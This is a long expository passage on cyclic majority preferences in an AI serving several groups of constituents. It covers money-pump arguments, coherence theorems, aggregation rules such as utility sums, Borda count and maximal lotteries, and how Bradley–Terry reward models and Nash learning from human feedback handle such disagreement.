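Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends cyclic preferences with a policy of self-regulation. Gustafsson explains that an agent following this policy avoids, if possible, any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. In the upfront pump, the AI refuses to pay because it wouldn't have picked A-minus from the full list.

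Gustafsson replies that the proof behind the upfront pump still applies, so by its own preferences the AI should have paid. Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents with cyclic preferences still avoid exploitation, even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it is highly relevant to Omohundro's forecast, because an AI that repairs its values to stop losing resources must first be losing some, and being judged irrational does not make it lose any.

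Self-regulation doesn't stop every money pump, and Gustafsson designed one to work against it. In a version with the three policies, the AI holds a ticket in a draw that will give it the clinic, the school or the road, each with a one-in-three chance. Before the draw, the broker offers to go away for one fee. If the AI refuses, he will come back after the draw and offer to swap the policy it drew for the one that beats it, for two fees. The AI knows that it would accept. Refusing now therefore means equal chances of the three policies with two fees paid, while paying now means the same chances with one fee paid, and all 100 constituents prefer to pay one fee.

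The AI wouldn't have picked either of these from the full list, because keeping the ticket for free and refusing all offers is better than both. But self-regulation forbids only what the agent can avoid, and the AI has to take one of the two. So the policy permits either choice, and the AI pays the single fee.

### Remembering what it turned down

Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems" for the claim that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none of them supports this claim, so he argues that there are no coherence theorems.

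John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem, which is that preferences over gambles fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Their theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that cost an agent money whatever happens, but they constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but only by assuming that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which aren't theorems and depend on premises about how agents choose.

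Thornley rejects one of those premises using the rule that an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. He made the rule for incomplete preferences, such as those the unanimity rule produces. Without Thornley's rule, an AI with such preferences might swap the clinic for the school and then the school for A-minus, losing a fee, though its preferences require neither swap. With the rule, the AI keeps the school, because it ranks A-minus below the clinic, which it has already given up. This involves no sacrifice, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to the school.

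Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He asks what would be irrational about deviating when the agent has no preference either way. Thornley's argument requires only that a capable agent could follow his rule and would have good reason to, so it can succeed even if deviating isn't irrational.

He also proves that the rule never makes such an agent act against its preferences, as long as it knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces a choice between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of these was no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because then by transitivity it would also be worse than X, and the agent would have had no reason to turn X down.

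An AI with a majority cycle doesn't have transitive preferences, so this proof doesn't cover it. The AI also can't use Thornley's other objection, that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness, because majority preferences are complete and Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't presuppose completeness anyway. Thornley doesn't apply his rule to cycles, so the application below is this report's own extension. It treats trading an option away as turning it down.

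In the simple pump, the AI trades the clinic for the road, by 60 to 40. It then refuses the school, because it has given up the clinic and the clinic beats the school. It stops with the road and one fee paid, just where backward induction left it. The upfront pump goes better:

| Choice | Turned down so far | New offer | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A-minus | Declines, as it foresees keeping the clinic for free |
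| 2 | A-minus | B | Declines, as A-minus beats B by 65 to 35 |
| 3 | A-minus and B | C | Declines, as B beats C by 75 to 25 |

The AI keeps the clinic and pays nothing. The rule permits this because neither A-minus nor the school beats the clinic. Only the refusal at choice 3 goes against a majority. Declining at choice 2 does not, because the AI knows it will then end up with the clinic, which beats the school.

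### Where the rule runs out

Suppose the AI is offered the clinic. If it declines, it is offered the school, and if it declines that too, it must choose between the road and option D, which leaves the money unspent and which all 100 constituents rank last. The AI passes up the clinic in the hope of getting the road, which beats the clinic. It must then pass up the school, because the clinic beats the school. But the school beats both the road and D, so the rule forbids both remaining options. Thornley proved that agents with transitive preferences never get stuck like this, but the proof doesn't cover agents with cyclic preferences.

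The broker who repeats every refused offer can create the same problem. After the AI trades the clinic for the road and refuses the school, the broker offers the school again. The rule forbids taking the school because of the clinic, which the AI gave up, and forbids keeping the road because of the school, which it refused.

The obvious supplement to the rule is to go back to the majority vote whenever the rule forbids every option. This sensibly picks the road over D, but it fails against a persistent broker who makes four offers. At the third offer, the rule forbids every option, and the AI takes the school by a vote of 75 to 25. At the fourth, the rule again forbids every option, and the AI pays to get the clinic back by a vote of 65 to 35. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because the AI would end up with the school if it refused the first offer, and it prefers A-minus to the school.

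A more cautious supplement works better. When the rule forbids every option, the AI keeps what it has unless every constituent prefers the change. It then chooses the road over D, and it refuses to trade the road for the school however often the broker offers. This handles the cases above, but that is far from a proof that it handles every case.

The draw that defeated self-regulation also poses a difficulty for Thornley's rule. By refusing to pay before the draw, the AI turns down a gamble that gives each of the three policies an equal chance, with one fee paid. If it then draws the clinic, the rule forbids it to buy the road only if a majority ranks the road below that gamble. The 40 who rank the road last would rank it below the gamble, and the 25 who rank it first would not. The outcome therefore depends on the 35 who rank it second, and their rankings of the policies don't show how they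 would compare a sure second choice with a gamble.

### Whether the AI still acts on its majority relation

At choice 3 of the upfront pump, the AI refuses the road while preferring it to the clinic, though it isn't obvious that this still counts as a preference. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options a certain way when comparing them, so in his terms the AI prefers the road and acts against its preference. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, the AI no longer prefers the road, at least at that point.

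The AI has not adopted a consistent order, because no single ranking of the three policies fits all its choices. In the upfront pump, it acts like an AI that ranks the clinic first. But if it starts with the school or the road and the broker makes the corresponding offers, it keeps the policy it started with. It also accepts a single free swap of the clinic for the road when there are no other offers before or after, which an AI that ranked the clinic first would never do. A ranking of whole histories could fit all these choices, but such rankings can fit any behaviour.

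The majority relation settles the AI's first choices, but later ones depend increasingly on what the AI has already chosen. At choice 3, 60 people want the road, and the AI overrules them because of two offers it has already refused. If the same choice came up on its own the next morning, those 60 would win. This seems to be a change in how the AI chooses more than in what it values, though the difference may matter little to the people it overrules.

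The change also gives power to whoever chooses the AI's starting option. A broker can't get a fee out of the AI, but the 40 people who rank the clinic first can get what they want by making sure the AI holds the clinic when the offers begin. Avoiding exploitation this way brings back the path dependence that made voting in rounds unattractive.

Levy (2014) notes in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that longstanding objections to the money pump show how an agent can avoid exploitation while remaining irrational. He argues that parallel objections apply to a newer, synchronic version of the pump, which its proponents hoped would undercut the original objections. If he is right, Gustafsson and Ahmed could both be correct, since an agent may be irrational and still avoid exploitation.

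### If no one offers the pump

A simpler defence is that a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* lists possible reasons why we don't see people being pumped. The right conditions may be too specific for an exploiter to find, the gains from each transaction may be too small to be worth pursuing, or people may recognise such schemes and refuse to take part. A less comforting possibility on the list is that pumping is common but the victims lose time, labour, attention or status instead of money.

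Gustafsson considers the likelihood of meeting a money pump irrelevant. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, since being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. But he says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The exposure argument is about those effects, so the two arguments don't conflict.

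One might go further and argue that every agent can be pumped, so being open to a pump shows nothing. Suppose the broker offers the clinic plus a dollar, then the clinic plus two dollars, and so on without end, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the AI accepts every offer. Each offer is better than the one before, so even an agent with consistent preferences seems bound to accept them all and lose. Gustafsson answers that an agent which expected to accept every later offer would refuse the first one, so rationality can't require accepting them all. Wherever the agent stops, it misses out on some money, so he counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept for free.

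An AI may be easier to exploit than a person. A person's cyclic preferences are mostly hidden from others, but a public body might well publish the rankings that its AI relies on. Anyone could then add up the three votes and work out which offers to make, and in what order.

Even without an adversary, the AI can waste resources as Omohundro's traveller does. Suppose it switches every month to whichever policy beats the current one, and each switch wastes $100 of design work. After a year it has gone round the cycle four times and is back at the clinic, having lost $1,200. All 100 constituents would prefer that it had never switched.

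Thornley's rule, with the more cautious supplement, would stop most of this. The AI would switch once, from the clinic to the road, and lose $100. Every month after that, it would refuse to switch to the school, even though 75 of its 100 constituents would want it to.

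## The view that values should be made consistent before the AI acts

Some people would rather fix the problem before the AI meets a broker. They see the cycle as a defect of the voting rule, since each constituent's own ranking is consistent, and they think designers should use a rule that can't produce one. Then there is no cycle for a broker to exploit or for the AI to repair. But many rules meet this requirement, and they rank different policies first.

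### Coherent extrapolated volition

Much of the early argument was about the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. "Coherence is not a simple question of a majority vote," Yudkowsky wrote, and he imagined a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity countering a slight, confused one among 60%. (If strengths simply add up, the 10% prevail when they care more than six times as much.) Under the proposal, if people's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

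Yudkowsky offered no formula for this weighing. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2011) asked whether Arrow's theorem rules one out. He wanted the AI to have no dictator, respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and decide the same way whenever it faced the same choice. Arrow's theorem rules this out if people's preferences are ordinal, meaning that they only rank options. Muehlhauser argued that they are cardinal, meaning that they also have strengths, because neuroscientists had found that the brain encodes them in a natural unit, nerve impulses per second.

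Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that ordinal preferences weren't the main obstacle. Economists already describe people by utility functions over gambles, which carry information about how strong preferences are. But multiplying someone's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, gives another function that describes exactly the same preferences. Each person therefore has infinitely many utility functions, and there is no obvious natural way to combine two people's sets of functions. A person's brain may happen to use one of these functions, but Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to let that determine how much the person counts. Another commenter supported this by pointing out that someone who could edit their own mind might multiply all their utilities by 100, which would change none of their own decisions but give them much more weight in collective ones.

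An anonymous post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), connected this debate to exploitation. It argued that a version of Arrow's theorem also covers cardinal preferences, so designers might have to give up either a fairness condition or transitivity. The author was reluctant to give up transitivity because an AI with cyclic preferences would accept a series of bets that it was sure to lose, which the post called "a clear existential risk". The money pumps show only that the AI would lose money in fees, and the post gave no argument that these losses would be catastrophic.

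Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if everyone had a utility function and the AI simply added them up, ignoring scale. Adding them gives each option a single total, so the options can be ranked without a cycle. The author conceded that the sum would be transitive and that the AI would be safe from such bets.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The most popular reply in that thread was that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi is more relevant here than Arrow's. Harsanyi first presented it in 1955, according to d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. It assumes that every person ranks gambles by expected utility and that the AI does too. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI. The AI's utility function must then have the form

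U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + k,

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utility functions, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights, and k is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the AI must also prefer whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Other formulas can give an AI consistent preferences that still lead it to choices that are worse for everyone it serves. Suppose the clinic is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, the school is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the road is worth 0.4 to each. An AI that cares about fairness might score each policy by the utility of whoever does worse. The clinic and the school both score 0, so a coin toss between them also scores 0, and the AI builds the road, which scores 0.4. But Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the coin toss, so both would have preferred it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it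 means for CEV* concludes from results like this that people who dislike adding utilities had "better learn to like it".

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the AI's preferences over gambles are consistent, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to make them consistent. Someone who defends cyclic values will reject that assumption. There is also an old dispute about whether Harsanyi's sum adds up people's welfare. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) notes that the economist Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. The theorem's utility functions represent how people rank gambles, and it takes a further argument to show that they measure how well off people are.

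Harsanyi proved that some set of weights must exist, but every set of positive weights satisfies his conditions, so a designer needs some other basis for choosing among them.

### Adding up the example

To add utilities for the 100 constituents, we need more than their rankings. Suppose each group assigns the policies the following utilities, with 1 for its favorite and 0 for its least favorite.

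| | Clinic (A) | School (B) | Road (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the 35 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each of the 25 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42.5 | 39 | 56.5 |

The road wins, followed by the clinic and then the school. This order overrules the largest of the three majorities, the 75 people who prefer the school to the road. Each of them prefers it by 0.1 points, a total of 7.5, while each of the other 25 prefers the road by 1 point, a total of 25. This is the kind of case Yudkowsky had in mind in 2004, where a small group with a strong preference outweighs a large group with a weak one.

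If the designers double the scores of the 40 people who rank the clinic first, to 2, 0.2 and 0, the new scores still represent the same choices, including choices between gambles. But the totals become 82.5 for the clinic, 43 for the school and 56.5 for the road, so the clinic wins. Any factor above 1.35 is enough. The school wins if the designers instead multiply the scores of the 35 people who rank it first by more than six. Any of the three policies can therefore win, depending on how the designers scale each group's scores.

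When everyone's scores must range from 0 to 1, as in the table, they depend on which options are on the list, even though giving everyone the same range looks fair. Suppose the clinic turns out to be impossible to build. It wasn't going to win, so removing it shouldn't matter. But everyone's scores for the school and the road must now stretch to fill the range. The 75 who slightly prefer the school now give it 1 and the road 0, so the school wins by 75 to 25.

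With only two options, this method is the same as majority voting, because everyone gives a full point to one option and nothing to the other. An AI that rescaled its constituents' utilities for each new pair of options would therefore still have cyclic preferences, with the clinic preferred to the school, the school to the road and the road to the clinic. Adding utilities removes the cycle only if the designers set the scales over one master list of options and never adjust them.

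The theorem that worried the 2013 author concerns this problem. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved it in 1977 for aggregation methods in which each person's utilities are known only up to a choice of scale and starting point. According to one commenter, Nisan, a method for fixing the scales must either give different answers when some options are removed or be discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in what people want can make the result jump. The 2013 author had taken continuity to be von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about gambles, but in Nisan's account it is a condition on the aggregation method. Another commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, questioned Kalai and Schmeidler's definition of a tiny change, which places someone who is completely indifferent far from anyone with a preference, however slight.

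The theorem doesn't apply if we take particular utility functions as given and never rescale them, as Yudkowsky's question assumed. But then we have to worry about utility monsters, people whose utilities are so large that maximizing the sum benefits them at everyone else's expense. Gwern, a commenter, compared the incentive to become one to the incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money, so that nobody gains influence just by having enormous utilities. Bidders could pay to prevent an option as well as to bring one about. If a losing option is removed, those who were paying to block it can spend their money elsewhere, which may change the winner. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Yudkowsky thought the violation was morally right.

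### Points for places

Designers who have only rankings can use the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda championed in the 18th century. Each constituent gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With three policies, the best gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none.

| | Clinic (A) | School (B) | Road (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
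| From the 35 | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| From the 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 105 | 110 | 85 |

The school wins under the Borda count, although it came last when the AI added utilities. The Borda count also adds up scores, but it places everyone's second choice halfway between their first and their last. The 40 people who rank the clinic first give the school a utility of 0.1, barely above the road, but the Borda count treats it as 0.5 for each of them.

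The resulting order (school, clinic, road) overrules two majorities, the 65 who prefer the clinic to the school and the 60 who prefer the road to the clinic. It also depends on the list of options. Without the road, the clinic would beat the school by 65 to 35. Adding an option can also change the winner, even if nobody ranks the new option first. Suppose the designers add A-minus, the clinic after a small fee, to the original three options, and every constituent ranks it just below the clinic. The clinic now wins with 205 points, against 145 each for the school and the road and 105 for A-minus, only because a worse version of it was added to the list.

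People can also gain by lying. If ten of the 40 who rank the clinic first claim to prefer the road to the school, the school falls to 100 points and the road rises to 95. The clinic still has 105 and wins. But if all 40 told the same lie, the road, the policy they like least, would win.

### Reward models as voting rules

Developers of language models already use a rule that can't produce a cycle. The reward models they fit to people's comparisons usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a a score r(a) and sets the chance that someone prefers a to b at

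P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

If two answers have equal scores, the chance is one half, and it rises towards one as a's score moves further above the other's. The model predicts a majority for a exactly when a has the higher score, so its predicted majorities always fit a single ranking of the answers.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied when such scores can represent majority preferences. They required only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score; the scores did not have to reflect the size of the majority. They proved that if no pair is tied, suitable scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also showed that any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so checking for cycles of three is enough.

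This establishes which scores could exist, but not which of them training produces. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda counts when it learns from people who disagree. They call the source of the disagreement hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't in the model's input, such as who is judging. Their result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

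*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), includes a proof that shows why. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted share of wins, averaged over all its opponents, equals its actual average share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average share. That average is a rescaled Borda count, which is the total number of votes an answer wins against all its opponents. The clinic, for instance, wins 65 votes against the school and 40 against the road, so its Borda count is 105.

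Fitting the model to the votes of the 100 constituents gives scores of about 0.07 for the clinic, 0.13 for the school and −0.20 for the road.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and school | 65% | 48% |
| School and road | 75% | 58% |
| Road and clinic | 60% | 43% |

The model lowers each majority by about 17 points, which turns two of the three into minorities. If the developers first replace each vote with its majority verdict, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, each policy wins one contest and loses one. All three then get the same score, and an AI trained on those scores would be indifferent between policies that its constituents care about a great deal.

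The Borda count can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose the 25 people who rank the road first switch to the ranking clinic, school, road, so that 65 people now hold it. The clinic beats both other policies by 65 to 35, everyone prefers the school to the road, and suitable scores exist by Liu and colleagues' theorem. But the school gets 135 points to the clinic's 130, so the fitted model puts the school first. A designer who adopts this rule to remove cycles therefore also changes decisions where majority voting produced no cycle.

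Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This helps the richer students a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot. Adding up the students' utilities would have favored mentioning the grants, but the training data contain only comparisons. Their paper proves that no method can always recover the order of total utilities from comparisons alone. The three-group example shows why, because many tables of utilities besides the one above fit the same votes.

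They also tested reward models on a real dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained only on the helpfulness judgments did so 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The constituents here are two values rather than two groups of people, and combining the judgments without recording which value each was based on produced a compromise that nobody had chosen.

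### When a reward model overrules everyone

A model that is free to give every answer its own score respects unanimity, because the Borda count does. Real reward models have to score answers outside their training data, so they compute scores from features of the answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They found that in this case the Bradley–Terry method and broad generalizations of it fail basic axioms, including unanimity, so the model may give one answer a higher score even when everyone prefers the other.

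Part of the problem is that a linear model can't produce some orders. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three options that differ in a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. If these are the clinic, the school and the road, a linear model that isn't indifferent can rank them only in that order or in reverse. It can't produce the other four orders, which include the Borda order and the order from adding utilities.

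More flexible models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a simple neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. They compare the cause to a limited budget. When constituents disagree, large differences between scores are penalised, so the model uses them mainly for comparisons that are common or involve big differences in features. It can then fail to follow a unanimous preference between options whose features differ only slightly.

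The clinic and A-minus differ in this way. All 100 constituents prefer the clinic without the fee, but the fee is small. A reward model that fails unanimity could rank A-minus higher, and an AI trained on it might then pay the fee without any broker tricking it, even though its preferences are perfectly consistent. The exploitation argument is about paying for something that was available for free, and an AI with consistent but wrong values can still do that.

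These proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model agrees with every unanimous preference if the differences between the options compared in training are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. Even then, the model can contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another.

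Nasipuri and colleagues write the axioms into the training problem instead. They let each answer's score depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. Where majority verdicts form a cycle, the method drops some of them, but it never drops a unanimous verdict. The corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a second version also penalizes mistakes by the linear part, which developers would use in practice. On a dataset of real people's judgments, this cut violations of unanimity and majority preference by 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is modest, and the result shows that the violations occur outside constructed examples.

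### Who chooses the rule

These methods move the arbitrary choice between consistent orders from the AI to its designers. With the same 100 constituents, the road wins when utilities are added, the school wins under the Borda count, and the clinic wins when one group's scale is doubled. Designers who know the rankings can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the rule, much as whoever sets the order of votes in a meeting can.

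Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in 2004. He wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", but acknowledged that they choose the starting point. He hoped to limit their influence by having the AI ask what method humanity would want and switch to it. He left open whether different starting points would all lead to the same final method.

Conitzer and colleagues argue, more modestly, that designers should choose the rule deliberately and draw on what social choice theorists know about each one. They expect this to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They contrast it with early work on constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles that the researchers admitted to having picked in a "fairly ad-hoc way". If designers choose the rule openly, the people who wanted the clinic can at least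 find out that they lost because of the Borda count, and argue for a different rule.

Designers can also collect better information. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people give ratings as well as comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal enough about the range of a population's preferences to pursue any chosen welfare goal. Better information narrows the choice, but the designers still have to decide how much weight to give each person's strong feelings. Other researchers would keep the pairwise majorities and train the model to randomize between answers instead.

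If designers let the constituents vote on the rule, and everyone knows which policy each rule would pick, the constituents will rank the rules just as they rank the policies. The doubled scale would beat the Borda count by 65 to 35, the Borda count would beat the plain sum by 75 to 25, and the plain sum would beat the doubled scale by 60 to 40. The vote can avoid this cycle only if it takes place before the constituents can tell which rule favors them.

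## The view that the cycle should be kept and choices made by lottery

Any consistent order of the three policies overrules at least one majority. Some social choice theorists would rather keep all three verdicts and have the AI choose its policy by lottery, with chances that depend on the votes. Their case is clearest when the three groups are the same size. Each policy then wins one vote and loses another, both by two to one, so a rule that treats all voters and all policies alike must declare a three-way tie, and a lottery is the natural way to break it.

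With groups of 40, 35 and 25, the policies are no longer in identical positions, so a rule could pick one without being biased towards it. But whichever policy the rule picked, a majority would still prefer another. With a well-chosen lottery, no majority would prefer an alternative before the draw, though one would prefer another policy to whichever was drawn.

### Maximal lotteries

One can compare two lotteries by drawing a policy from each and holding a vote between the two policies. The expected margin is the average margin of these votes over all possible draws. A maximal lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every other lottery, and so against every individual policy.

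The lottery picks the clinic, the school and the road with probabilities a, b and c. Against choosing the clinic for certain, it loses by 30 points when it picks the school and wins by 20 when it picks the road, so 20c must be at least 30b for the lottery not to lose on average. Likewise, 30a must be at least 50c for it not to lose to the school, and 50b must be at least 20a for it not to lose to the road. All three conditions can hold only if each is an equality, which gives the clinic a 50% chance, the school 20% and the road 30%.

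| Lottery against | Clinic drawn (50%) | School drawn (20%) | Road drawn (30%) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| School | +15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Road | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with each of the three policies, and the case for it is only that nothing beats it. Each policy's chance of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two. The clinic has the highest chance because the road, the only policy that beats it, loses heavily to the school.

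*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) credits the mathematician Germain Kreweras with proposing a version of this rule in 1965 and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn with proposing the one above in 1984. Kreweras's version counts only which policy wins each vote and would give each policy a one-third chance. An AI whose values consist only of the majority relation has just this information. To use Fishburn's version, it must also care how large the majorities are.

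A maximal lottery exists for any finite set of options. Suppose two players each name a policy in secret, and the player whose policy loses the vote gives the other points equal to the margin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each player has a mix of policies, which is a maximal lottery, that at least breaks even on average whatever the other does. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing AI agents when people's combined preferences among them form a cycle.

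When one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses it with 100% probability. If 65 people rank the policies clinic, school, road, the AI therefore builds the clinic, whereas the Borda count could choose the school. Adding A-minus, which changed the Borda winner, doesn't affect the maximal lottery because A-minus has no chance of being chosen.

Brandl and Brandt prove that, given mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with two kinds of consistency. First, if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, they still choose it when they merge. Second, if every voter ranks several variants of an option next to one another, the variants share that option's probability according to the votes among them, and the other options' probabilities don't change. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule that works without randomness can combine the first kind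 of consistency with even a weaker form of the second.

The chances can still respond to votes in perverse ways. Suppose ten of the 40 people who rank the clinic first move the road from last place to first, giving the ranking C, A, B. The groups become 30, 35 and 35, and the lottery gives the clinic 30%, the school 40% and the road 30%. The road's chance is unchanged, and the school's has doubled even though all ten moved it down to last. In the new population, ten people who rank the road first could get a lottery they prefer by pretending to rank it last.

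### A theory of choice that allows cycles

Fishburn also developed a general theory of preferences like these, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Ordinary expected utility theory gives each option a number. Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair, which is positive if the agent prefers x to y. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). "Bilinear" means that the value for two lotteries p and q is the probability-weighted average over the pairs they can produce:

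φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is above zero. For the AI, φ is the table of margins, with φ(A, B) = 30, φ(B, C) = 50 and φ(C, A) = 20. If φ(x, y) always equals u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) characterises these preferences by three axioms. Continuity means that a tiny change in the chances never reverses a strict preference. Convexity means that if p and r are both better than q, so is any mixture of p and r. The third axiom, symmetry, is a technical condition on how indifferences line up, and Fishburn himself was unsure whether it was more than a convention. The preferences are still complete, because φ is always positive, negative or zero. Continuity and convexity alone guarantee a best lottery on any finite menu,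 provided the agent may mix the options. If it has to name one policy, it still has no best choice.

The theory drops transitivity and independence. Under independence, an agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers a coin toss between p and some r to the same toss between q and r. The AI violates this because it prefers the clinic to the school by 30 points, but prefers a toss between the school and the road to a toss between the clinic and the road by 10. When the clinic toss is compared with the school toss, the four possible comparisons have margins of 30 (clinic against school), −20 (clinic against road), −50 (road against school) and 0 (road against road), which average −10.

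Preferring a lottery between the school and the road to one between the clinic and the road is hard to defend if the same coin toss decides both. Tails gives the road in both lotteries, while heads gives the school in one and the clinic in the other, and the AI prefers the clinic. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the two lotteries as separate draws. An AI that judged each offer on its own would pay to replace the clinic with the school before the toss and, if the coin came up heads, pay again to get the clinic back.

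These concessions allow the theory to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. Brandl and Brandt prove that if collective preferences may be intransitive and mixtures count as outcomes, comparing lotteries by expected margin is the only rule that respects unanimity, treats everyone alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the proof relies on the strong assumption that each constituent prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. Someone who ranks the clinic first, the school second and the road third must then be indifferent between the school and an even chance of the clinic or the road. With the utilities used earlier (1 for the clinic, 0.1 for the school and 0 for the road), the same person would much prefer the gamble.

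### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can aim for a maximal lottery without calculating one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a training method for this, usually shortened to NLHF, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. Developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, which scores each answer alone, it can represent a cycle.
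2. They set up a game between two policies. "Policy" here means a language model's probabilities of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer that answer to the other one.
3. They train one policy against the other. The opponent, in the main version of the method, is a blend of the current model and the original one. The preference model's verdict on each pair of answers serves as the reward.
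4. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The equilibrium policy becomes the finished model.

In symbols, the developers look for the policy π that maximises its worst result against any opponent π′:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

If the prompt asks which project to fund and the only possible answers are the three policies, the equilibrium is to answer "clinic" half the time, "school" a fifth of the time and "road" the rest. If a rival always answers "road", people prefer the rival's answer exactly half the time, counting identical answers as ties.

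Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this objective yields the maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random. They also tested it on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, green and blue, and the training data were 2,048 synthetic comparisons from three equal groups whose combined majority preferences formed a cycle. The model trained towards the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time. The model trained on a reward model always answered green, although the population as a whole didn't favour green. The experiment confirms the mathematics in a case where the answer was already known, but it used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it provides little evidence of how the method handles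 real disagreement.

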